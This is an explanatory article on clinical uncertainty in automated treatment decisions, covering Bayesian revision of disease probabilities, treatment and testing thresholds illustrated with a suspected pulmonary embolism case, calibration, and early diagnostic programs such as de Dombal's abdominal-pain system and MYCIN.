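# Clinical uncertainty in automated treatment decisions: how it is measured, shown and revised

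## What can be uncertain when a patient needs treatment?

Clinical uncertainty means that doctors are unsure what is wrong with a patient, what care to give, or how the illness will develop. It is normal in medicine because tests miss diseases and give false alarms, many illnesses begin with the same few symptoms, and a drug that helps one patient may do nothing for the next. Doctors handle this uncertainty with judgment and, increasingly, with decision-support systems. This software uses a patient's data to advise on diagnosis or treatment, or in some cases to decide. Some of these systems are formulas with a few inputs. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from the records of past patients, or language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and answer in text.

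Many systems that automate treatment decisions express uncertainty as a probability, for example a 20% chance that a tumour is malignant. Somebody then has to use that figure to decide whether to treat, test further or wait, and revise it when new evidence arrives. How to do this well depends on what is uncertain, because tests, such as blood tests, can settle only some questions.

### From first complaint to working diagnosis

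Diagnosis starts with a complaint that could have several causes. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) describes a 55-year-old man who felt discomfort in the centre of his chest while gardening. His general practitioner first has to consider muscle pain, acid reflux, angina (pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), anxiety and, less probably, a spasm of the gullet or a clot in the lung. Doctors call such a list the differential diagnosis. Ideally, each possibility on it has a probability, which changes as findings come in. The man's discomfort came with exertion and went away with rest, which makes angina much more probable and muscle pain or reflux less probable. His diabetes and family history of heart disease also make angina more probable, but by a smaller amount. A normal heart tracing at rest changes the probabilities little, since it does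 not exclude angina. Then a blood test shows a raised level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, which makes the heart by far the most likely source of the discomfort.

Willis also gives a simplified version with numbers, in which four diagnoses start at 25% each. One informative finding then raises the first to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each. A doctor might now adopt the first as the working diagnosis, acting on it while staying open to revising it, even though there is still a 30% chance that it is wrong.

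*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a US National Academies study of diagnostic error, describes diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form or revise a working diagnosis, and repeat these steps if they judge that they don't know enough. Reaching a firm answer often takes some time. *Coping with uncertainty in clinical practice* (Scott, Doust and colleagues, 2023) reports a British study of 50 new patients in primary care, fewer than half of whom had a certain diagnosis by the end of the first consultation. In an American emergency department, doctors still had no diagnosis for almost a third of 592 breathless patients after the full standard work-up.

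Treatment cannot always wait until the diagnosis is certain. The committee says doctors need to reduce uncertainty only far enough to make a good decision about care. They weigh how sure they are of the diagnosis against the possible benefits and harms of treatment and of further investigation, including the harm of delay. Someone recently exposed to HIV may start antiviral drugs as a precaution, because the drugs carry less risk than the infection would. Willis describes a four-year-old with a fever and a rash that looks viral, until the clinician notices mottled skin and slow blood return in the legs. Those signs raise the possibility of a serious bacterial infection, so the child needs hospital care and antibiotics at once, even though the diagnosis is still uncertain.

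A test can be so risky that doctors choose to treat without it. The National Academies committee describes a 90-year-old lawyer with a new 1.5-centimetre nodule in the lung. A biopsy carried so high a risk of death, and cancer was so likely, that the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating for cancer without one. The treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating should do more good than harm, therefore depends on the possible harms and benefits in each case.

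Early treatment can also test a diagnosis, though poorly. A patient may recover for reasons unrelated to the drug, or may not respond to it even if the diagnosis is correct.

### What the doctor may not know

The diagnosis is only one of the things that can be uncertain. Scott and colleagues give the example of an older, overweight smoker who gets breathless on exertion. Heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) and lack of fitness could all explain the breathlessness, and they are treated differently.

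Doctors may know the diagnosis and still not know how the illness will progress. With a first episode of depression, the pressing question can be whether the patient will become suicidal. A firm diagnosis also does not show whether a treatment will work for a particular patient. *Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola, 2025) gives the example of chemotherapy, whose effect varies widely between patients with cancer, partly because their bodies break down the drugs differently and partly because their tumours differ.

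How the patient weighs the possible outcomes can also be uncertain. A test for prostate cancer may catch a dangerous tumour early, but it may also lead to treatment that causes incontinence or impotence. The general practitioners in *General Practitioners’ Experiences of, and Responses to, Uncertainty in Prostate Cancer Screening* could not predict which of these outcomes a given man would have, and the balance of benefit and risk depended in part on his values. He may not know those values until someone asks about them, and they cannot be learned from data about his prostate.

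A decision-support system usually addresses only one of these unknowns. For example, software that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant does not necessarily estimate how long surgery would extend the patient's life, or what she would give up for the extra time.

Researchers have proposed many finer classifications. Jack, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *What aspects of clinical uncertainty are addressed by published competencies*, built theirs from 44 studies of doctors and medical students. It has six types:

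- scientific or technical uncertainty, which takes in most questions of diagnosis, prognosis and treatment effect;
- conceptual uncertainty, as when a doctor has to fit a general guideline to a particular patient;
- uncertainty in the patient's presentation, where the patient's information does not fit together;
- personal and communication uncertainty, including doubt about what the patient wants;
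- practical or system uncertainty;
- ethical or moral uncertainty.

The typology includes some unknowns that a purely medical list leaves out. Jack and colleagues believe that no earlier scheme had treated the patient's presentation as a type of its own. Practical uncertainty is also easy to overlook. Scott and colleagues mention a patient who needs a biopsy of an artery in the temple, when it is unclear which of four kinds of specialist should perform it. Such questions matter a good deal to patients. *Characterizing uncertainty in goals-of-care discussions among black and white patients*, a study of conversations about serious illness, found that practical uncertainty came up more often than scientific uncertainty when patients and families asked for information.

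Jack and colleagues also separate the subject of the uncertainty from its properties, which they take from earlier work by Han and colleagues. Probability is the unpredictability of events. Ambiguity means that the information is unreliable, inadequate or not credible, and complexity means that there are too many interacting causes to follow. Software that displays "20%" expresses probability, but the user cannot tell from the figure whether it rests on ten good trials or one bad one. The typology is limited as evidence because Jack and colleagues had to reconcile inconsistent terms across the studies and have not shown that doctors who use it make better decisions.

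### Chance and missing knowledge

Statisticians use a simpler distinction that applies to all these types, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation between patients. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that two patients may look identical to the best possible model and still have different outcomes. More data of the same kind would not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a test nobody has run, a trial nobody has done, or a model trained on too few patients. More data or a better model could reduce it.

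Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues call all uncertainty that arises in the data "aleatoric", including gaps in a patient's record. By the definitions above, a gap in the record is epistemic, since someone could fill it. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart in practice. If a genetic difference explains why a drug fails in some patients, those failures look like chance to a doctor without the genetic test.

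Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to seek information, while aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to manage risk by choosing the option with the best odds, watching the patient closely, and agreeing beforehand what to do if things go badly. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) turns this distinction into rules for software and illustrates them with an invented patient, a 65-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease who arrives in hospital mildly confused. At first the system's estimate of high blood sugar is uncertain because a blood panel and the readings from a glucose monitor are missing, so the software prompts the clinician to obtain them. Later the record is complete, but the patient's exact response to insulin remains hard to predict, so the software should stop suggesting tests and advise standard care. The clinician makes the final choice of dose because failing kidneys make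 an insulin overdose especially dangerous.

Under this scheme, the same 20% margin of uncertainty could lead to a blood test, acceptance, or a human decision. The design is sensible, but Zikos and colleagues have not tried it on real cases, and it works only if software can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

The distinction is also slightly too simple, because some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced in principle but not in time to treat the patient. Scott and colleagues cite patients with fatigue and "brain fog" after COVID-19, for whom it is unclear which treatments help. Until research provides the answer, the doctor must manage the uncertainty as a risk, much as if it were chance. The lawyer with the lung nodule is another exception, because the information existed but cost too much to get.

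### What 20% means for 100 patients

A system is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the disease occurs among the patients given them. If it gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of pneumonia, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. The same should hold across the system's whole range, so that about 5 in 100 patients have the disease where it gives 5%, and about 70 in 100 where it gives 70%.

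Calibration is a property of groups. If 100 patients are each given a 20% risk of being ill and 20 of them are ill, the estimates are calibrated, but they do not identify those 20. A system could be calibrated by giving every patient the average rate, which would not help anyone choose between patients. Even when calibration is good, the estimate for one patient can be uncertain.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk can vary from one model to another. They trained tens of thousands of models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied them to the same 100 real patients. When they kept the modelling choices fixed and only drew different samples of 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. They then also varied the modelling choices, using 594 combinations of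 algorithm, measurement, handling of missing data and source hospital. The span rose to 39 points on average, and for one patient it covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%.

On average, the models still performed well, ranking a patient with cancer above one without about 93% of the time. But at a threshold of 10%, which is common for this decision, an average of 11% of the models would have pointed to a different decision from the majority. Increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients had hardly helped, lowering that share only from 12% to 11%. A doctor who sees the output of a single model therefore can't see most of this epistemic uncertainty.

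The exact spans are specific to this example. The training patients were synthetic, with the statistical properties of real ones, and 37% of them had cancer, a high rate that widens the spans. The team used the same six predictors throughout, which probably narrows them. Barreñada and colleagues argue that using such a model is still justified if decisions based on it lead to better results across a population. They want doctors to treat the individual figure as one input to a conversation with the patient.

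### When experts disagree

Calibration depends on someone eventually establishing who had the disease, but some judgments have no agreed answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading the same breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% for atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer). Pathologists who later reread an atypia slide agreed with their own earlier reading 53% of the time. A model's 60% probability of atypia can therefore only mean that a particular set of readers would give that label to roughly 60% of such slides.

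Doctors can apparently agree that medicine has no clear answer, but disagree more when they have to guess at missing facts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed data from HealthBench, a test in which physicians judge whether language models' answers to health questions meet set criteria. The physicians split in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. A separate group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty was present in a subset of the questions. The judges split in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording. They split in 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, practically the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

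So some disagreement comes from epistemic uncertainty, and asking the patient another question might resolve it. The evidence for this is limited, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, nearly all cases had just two judges, and grading a chatbot's answer is a different task from treating someone. Collecting more data of the same kind won't resolve disagreement that remains after everyone has the same facts. Either the experts have to agree on a definition, or the system has to show that they disagree.

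### Software that warns, recommends or acts

How much these uncertainties matter depends on what the software does with its estimate. At the lowest level of automation, it only warns staff. The design in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* triggers an active alert when, for instance, the probability of a complication exceeds a cut-off chosen by the hospital unit. Less urgent findings stay on a dashboard until a clinician looks. An overestimate can distract staff with a needless alert, and an underestimate can leave them without a warning, but they still work out what is wrong and what to do.

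At the next level, the software recommends actions. The same heart-surgery system can suggest a repeat heart tracing or a change of drugs, so one product may work at more than one level. Other tools propose a therapy for breast cancer. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, the advisory level requires a clinician to approve or reject each output before it is carried out. The clinician can then consider information the software lacks, such as the patient's preferences or a fact missing from the record.

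At the highest level of automation, the software's output takes effect without a clinician's decision on the individual case. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* classes IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, as fully automated. IDx-DR delivers a diagnostic result, which is a weaker form of action than issuing prescriptions. Because no clinician checks each case, a fully automated system has to detect the patients for whom its estimate is too uncertain to use. Some designs are only partially automated for this reason. The partially automated systems in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis of automated medical decisions, decide most cases themselves and require human input in certain others.

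## How does a finding change the probability of a disease, and when is it high enough to treat?

A finding that is more common in people with a disease than in people without it makes the disease more probable, and a finding that is less common makes it less probable. Doctors and software can calculate the new probability, called the post-test probability, from two numbers. The pre-test probability is the probability of the disease before the finding is known. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Doctors can then compare the post-test probability with the treatment threshold, which they can also calculate.

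Suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, is a useful example because both possible mistakes can be fatal. A clot may go untreated, or a patient without one may be given anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots from forming), which can cause fatal bleeding. The patient and her figures are illustrative, and are followed by published measurements as a check.

### Bayes' rule in odds

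Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability, is simplest in odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

For a test that is either positive or negative, the likelihood ratios are calculated from its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and its specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative result.

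Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, and the doctor puts the probability of a lung clot at 15%, or odds of 0.176. The doctor orders a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. The test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises the odds to 0.335, a probability of 25%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the odds to 0.0176, a probability of 1.7%.

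Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 2,000 patients like her, 300 have a clot, and 285 of those test positive. Of the 1,700 without a clot, 850 also test positive. So 285 of the 1,135 patients who test positive have a clot (25%), compared with 15 of the 865 who test negative (1.7%), which makes the test good at showing that a clot is unlikely but poor at confirming one.

The rule also works for a whole differential diagnosis. The software multiplies the probability of each disease by the probability of the finding in that disease, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In Willis's example, a finding raised one of four equally likely diagnoses to 70%, so it must have been seven times as probable under that diagnosis as under each of the others.

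### The treatment threshold

The probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on the treatment's net benefit, B, and its net harm, H. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as how much better off someone with the disease is with treatment than without it, after allowing for side effects, and H as how much worse off someone without the disease is if treated.

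If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when the benefit is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) > H / B, and therefore:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is nine times the harm of treating one who doesn't, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At that probability, nine of every ten people treated would not have a clot, and the combined harm to them would equal the benefit to the tenth.

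In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) calculates the threshold for treating a suspected clot in a deep leg vein, based on short-term deaths. Habbema estimates that 10% of patients with such a clot die without anticoagulants and 2% die with them, so B is 8 percentage points. The drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1% of people without a clot, so H is 1 point. The threshold is therefore 1/9, or 11.1%. If the ratio of benefit to harm could be anywhere from 5:1 to 15:1, the threshold lies between 1 in 6 and 1 in 16. For patients whose probability is in that range, considerations other than short-term deaths become more important.

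Treatment thresholds differ greatly between diseases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

### When testing is better than treating or waiting

The treatment threshold is enough to decide whether to treat when no further test is available. When a test is available, the doctor has three options, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds to separate them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

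de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for these thresholds when the test makes mistakes but does no harm. A harmful test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile. If T is the harm to each person who has the test, the formulas become:

testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

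test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

The next test for the breathless woman would be a CT scan of the arteries in her lungs. Suppose the scan has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%. If one unit is the harm of treating someone who has no clot, then H = 1 and B = 9. Suppose also that the scan's radiation and dye do 0.15 units of harm. The testing threshold is then 0.19/7.51, or about 2.5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.81/2.49, or about 32.5%.

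These limits follow from the value of information, which is the improvement in the expected outcome when the doctor can act on the test result. Take 1,000 patients with a 25% probability of a clot. Without a scan, the best policy is to treat them all. If doctors scan them and treat only those with a positive result, they spare 720 of the 750 people without a clot an unnecessary treatment, a gain of 720 units. They also miss 17% of the 250 clots, at a loss of 9 units each, or about 380 units in total. The value of information is therefore about 340 units. The scans themselves do 150 units of harm, so scanning is better than treating everyone by about 190 units.

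If the probability of a clot before the scan were 40%, the same scan would not help. Even a negative result would leave a probability of 10.6%, which is above the treatment threshold, so the doctor would treat the patient either way. At 2%, a positive result would change the decision, but so few patients have a clot that the harm of scanning everyone outweighs the expected gain.

A test's accuracy has a large effect on the highest probability of disease at which testing is still the best choice. In one example, Habbema assumes that an X-ray of the leg veins with injected dye is always correct but kills 0.2% of patients. Testing is then the best choice between 2.5% and 80%. The lung scan's range ends at 32.5%, mainly because the scan misses 17% of clots, so a negative result is not enough to safely rule out a clot that is strongly suspected.

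### One patient over two days

The table puts the steps together for the breathless woman, with the same illustrative figures.

| Time | New finding | Probability of a lung clot | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Symptoms and examination | 15% | Do the blood test |
| Day 1 | Positive blood test | 25% | Do the CT scan |
| Day 1 | Negative CT scan | 5.6% | Give no anticoagulant; scan the legs next morning |
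| Day 2 | Positive leg scan | 54% | Give an anticoagulant |

Her 15% probability of disease is already above the treatment threshold, so a doctor who had no tests available would treat her. The blood test is a better first step because it does hardly any harm, and a negative result would lower her probability to 1.7%, below the range in which the CT scan is worthwhile. In the group of 2,000, negative results would spare 865 people a scan. Her result is positive, which raises her probability to 25%, within that range.

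A positive CT scan, with a likelihood ratio of about 21, would have raised the probability to 87% and led to treatment. Her scan is negative. That result has a likelihood ratio of 0.18 and lowers the probability to 5.6%, which is below 10%, so the doctor does not give an anticoagulant. But about one in 18 such patients still has a clot, so another test is worth doing if it is safe. An ultrasound scan of the legs, where lung clots often start, is nearly harmless, and a positive result would raise the probability well above 10%.

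The leg scan is positive, and its likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds from 0.059 to 1.19 and the probability to 54%. The doctor now treats her. Waiting was still the better choice the day before, given the evidence the doctor had then. The case for treatment is now even stronger than a 54% probability alone would make it, because doctors also give anticoagulants for a clot in a deep leg vein.

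The first steps match current advice. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) recommends a D-dimer test when the probability is below 50%, and imaging when D-dimer is raised or the probability is above 50%.

Published figures for the tests are close to the illustrative ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of strategies for the diagnosis of suspected pulmonary embolism*, by Roy, Colombet and colleagues, pooled studies published between 1990 and 2003. It found likelihood ratios of 0.08 for a negative result on the most sensitive kind of D-dimer test, 0.11 for a negative CT scan and 16.2 for a positive leg scan. With its figures for the two scans, the woman's final probability is 37% instead of 54%. The leg scan's likelihood ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 to 46.7, but even the lower limit gives a final probability of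 17%, which is above the treatment threshold.

The CT scan's accuracy is a bigger source of doubt. The sensitivity of 83% comes from *Multidetector computed tomography for acute pulmonary embolism* (2006), a trial that excluded 51 inconclusive scans from the calculation. A more recent paper on D-dimer testing, *The Potential Effect on the Number of Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiography*, cites a sensitivity of 96% to 100%. At 96%, the negative scan would have lowered the woman's probability to 1.4%, and scanning would be worthwhile up to a probability of about 61%. That may partly explain why the guideline recommends imaging for patients above 50%, who would be treated without a scan under the illustrative thresholds. A scan also shows the clot's location and size, which the simple calculation leaves out.

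Even the definition of a positive test involves a trade-off between harms. Saad, Raye and Manners (2026), in *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds*, looked at 291 patients aged 50 or over who had a CT scan after a positive D-dimer test. Raising the cut-off with the patient's age would have avoided 21.7% of the scans without missing any of the clots found. A fixed cut-off of 1,000 micrograms per litre would have avoided 46.7% but missed three clots, or about 24 more scans avoided than with the age-adjusted rule for each clot missed. With the illustrative harms, the fixed cut-off is worse, because 24 scans do 3.6 units of harm and a missed clot does 9. The study was small and had no follow-up.

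### If the starting probability is wrong

The calculation needs a pre-test probability, which may be only a guess. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) asked emergency doctors to estimate the probability of a lung clot before they knew any test results, and followed 8,138 patients for 45 days. Of the patients whom doctors put below 15%, 3.0% had a clot in the lungs or a deep vein, compared with 10.4% of those put at 15–40% and 31.1% of those put above 40%. The estimates for the two higher groups were therefore too high on average.

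Data from other hospitals can mislead too. In the studies that Roy and colleagues pooled, 30% of patients with a suspected lung clot had one, compared with 6.9% in the study by Kline and colleagues. A program that took its starting probability from the first group would greatly overestimate the risk in the second.

The next table repeats the woman's three results with different starting points: the three rates that Kline and colleagues observed, and the original 15%.

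| Starting probability | After positive blood test | After negative CT scan | After positive leg scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 10.4% | 18% | 3.8% | 44% |
| 15% | 25% | 5.6% | 54% |
| 31.1% | 46% | 13% | 75% |

The final decision is the same in every row. Any starting probability above about 1.6% would lead to treatment after these three results, so the doctor does not need to know whether 15% is exactly right. The decision on day one depends more on the starting probability, because a patient who started at 31.1% would still be above the treatment threshold after the negative CT scan.

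Real patients with a high starting probability sometimes have a clot that the scan misses. In *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability*, Akhter, Kline and colleagues reanalysed the American part of the same data. Among patients with a high Wells score, which estimates the probability of a lung clot from a points system, 37.4% had a clot. Of the 130 whose CT scan was negative, 16 (12.3%) had a clot. Bayes' rule with the illustrative scan predicts 9.6%, well within the study's margin of error. Some of the clots may have formed after the scan, which would make the scan look less accurate than it was.

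A doctor often needs to know only which side of a threshold the patient is on. Kline and colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set a testing threshold of 2% for a lung clot, meaning that patients with a lower probability should not be tested. They then checked eight criteria, such as being under 50 and having no swelling in one leg. Of the 1,666 patients who met all eight and whose doctor estimated the probability of a clot at below 15%, 16 (1.0%) had a clot or died within 45 days. A doctor can skip the tests for such patients without knowing whether the true figure is 0.5% or 1.5%, because both are below 2%.

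### Whose harms and benefits?

B and H are partly judgments about what matters, and doctors do not seem to weigh them according to the formula. In their review of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found that calculated treatment thresholds were mostly around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%.

In one of the studies de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, 28 health professionals in Rwanda put the treatment threshold at 52.5%. The threshold calculated from published risks was 2.7%. Using the participants' own estimates of those risks gave 2.8%, so their estimates can't explain the gap. When the calculation also included cost and regret at having harmed a patient, the threshold rose to 11.9%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians may count a death they cause by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated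 disease. The formula can include that preference as a larger H, but it can't be used to judge whether the preference is right.

The threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. Another study in the review asked doctors to choose between testing, treating and doing neither in invented cases of people with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied a threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient but only 3.4% for an unstable one. The difference makes sense because an unstable patient has more to lose from delay. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that the threshold changes as the patient improves or deteriorates. A patient can therefore cross it even if her probability of disease stays the same.

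Patients also differ in how bad they consider the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this to the formula. In the lung-clot example, suppose that the drug does 10 units of good to someone with a clot and 1 unit of harm to anyone who takes it, so that H is 1 and the net benefit, B, is 9. For a patient who dreads bleeding twice as much, H is 2 and B is 8, which raises her threshold from 10% to 20%. She would still accept treatment at 54%. At 17%, the result from the least favourable published figures, she would reasonably decline a drug that the average patient should take, but software with one fixed threshold would give both patients the same advice.

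Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against using the formula when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has finished the first months of treatment for a clot has to decide whether to continue. If the software includes a second clot both as the disease she may have and as the harm of leaving that disease untreated, it counts the clot twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the diagnosis as certain and set a threshold for the risk of another clot. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of new clots that treatment prevents. If a drug seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots, treatment would be worthwhile above a risk of 2.5%, provided the patient considered the drug's harm as bad as another clot.

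### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't, and many findings aren't. Suppose that a fast pulse and fast breathing each have a likelihood ratio of 3 for a lung clot. If the probability starts at 15%, the fast pulse raises it to 35% and the fast breathing raises it to 61%. But if everyone with a fast pulse also breathes fast, the second finding adds no information and the probability should stay at 35%. The same mistake occurs when a doctor includes a swollen leg in the initial estimate and a program then multiplies by the likelihood ratio for it.

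The two-day example may have this fault. CT scans probably miss small clots more often than large ones, and patients with small lung clots may also have less clot in their legs for an ultrasound to find. If so, a likelihood ratio of 20 is too high for someone whose CT scan has just been negative.

Studies that combine tests show that this assumption can be unsafe. Roy and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for a negative CT scan and 0.67 for a negative leg scan. Multiplying these gives 0.07, but in studies where patients had both tests, the ratio for two negative results was 0.04. Multiplication therefore understated the evidence against a clot, though differences between the studies may explain the gap. Akhter and colleagues found the opposite. In their high-risk patients, adding a negative D-dimer test to a negative CT scan should have reduced the share with a clot from 12.3% to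 little more than 1%. Two of the 16 patients with both negative results (12.5%) had a clot, though 16 patients are too few to settle whether multiplication overstated the evidence.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring each combination of findings directly, but this quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations.

### Early programs and their shortcuts

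The first diagnostic programs had to work around this. In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal's team built a program for sudden abdominal pain, which may need an urgent operation or none. It used Bayes' rule and treated the symptoms as independent, an approach known as simple Bayes. For each disease, the program started with how common the disease was and multiplied that by the probability of each of the patient's symptoms in that disease. It then rescaled the results so that they added up to 100%.

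The shortcut worked surprisingly well. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the program with doctors on 304 patients as they arrived. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, significantly more often than the most senior doctor to see each patient. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) later applied a Bayesian program to 1,196 emergency patients in the same city, whose findings doctors had recorded on a structured form.

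A much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), later compared a period when doctors could use the program to an earlier one when they couldn't. It covered eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the program's probabilities from the effects of training, feedback or more careful recording of symptoms.

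High accuracy also doesn't prove that the probabilities were right. When a program counts overlapping symptoms twice, the leading diagnosis often stays the same, but its probability becomes too extreme. The program may name the right disease but give it a probability of 99% when 80% would be correct. This error matters when someone has to compare the probability with a treatment threshold, but it matters little if the doctor only wants the most probable diagnosis. To address this problem, Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, used hospital records of abdominal pain to estimate the probabilities of nine diagnostic groups without the simple-Bayes assumption.

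MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections, used a different method. Specialists supplied rules of the form "if these findings are present, then this organism is likely". Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measured how strongly the evidence supported or opposed the conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy, so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8.

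MYCIN's designers wanted an alternative to probability theory, which seemed to require far more data than they had. But *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) showed that much of their method was equivalent to probability theory with an assumption of independence. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) found that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined the factors, and that any consistent version was a likelihood ratio on a different scale.

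If a positive certainty factor is 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio), then certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 2. The product of these ratios is 5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.8, the same figure MYCIN's formula gives. So MYCIN was in effect multiplying likelihood ratios, and could count evidence twice just as simple Bayes could. In a later article, *The Certainty Factor Model*, Heckerman argued that in some circumstances MYCIN's method assumed even more independence than simple Bayes did. He traced the fault to treating each uncertain rule as a separate module, when the weight of one finding often depends on which others are present.

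On this reading, certainty factors have another drawback for treatment decisions: they measure the change in a disease's probability but not the probability itself. A factor of 0.8 would raise the probability from 1% to about 5%, or from 50% to 83%. A doctor who knows only the factor cannot tell whether the patient is above the treatment threshold.

A belief network is a diagram in which arrows connect diseases and findings. Each item has a table of probabilities that depends only on the items with arrows leading to it, so the network can represent the dependence between findings without measurements of every combination. If fast breathing depends on both the clot and the pulse, the network can store that relationship and give the second finding less weight. Heckerman and Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that such networks overcame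 many of the limitations of certainty factors.

In the 1980s, Heckerman and colleagues developed Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes from the features a pathologist sees under the microscope. It first used simple Bayes, then a belief network that represented the most important dependencies between features. It could also suggest which feature to examine next by estimating how much examining it would improve the decision. Building the network took experts' time, because they had to decide which features depended on each other and supply many of the probabilities.

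### Judging a model by its decisions

The treatment threshold can also show whether a model is worth using at all. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since it gives a missed clot the same weight as an unnecessary treatment. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses the threshold to weigh the two errors. For N patients and a threshold of t, a model's net benefit is:

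net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

True positives are patients the model would treat who have the disease, and false positives are those it would treat who don't. The last term is the weight given to each false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one correct one. A hospital that uses the common 10% threshold for ovarian tumours therefore accepts this weighting, even if nobody there has stated it.

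If doctors had only the blood test for the 2,000 breathless patients and treated everyone with a positive result, they would treat 285 people with a clot and 850 without one. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.143 − 0.047, or about 0.095. Treating everybody gives 0.056, and treating nobody always gives zero. The blood test therefore beats treating everybody by 0.04, which is equivalent to finding 40 more clots per 1,000 patients without treating any more people without a clot.

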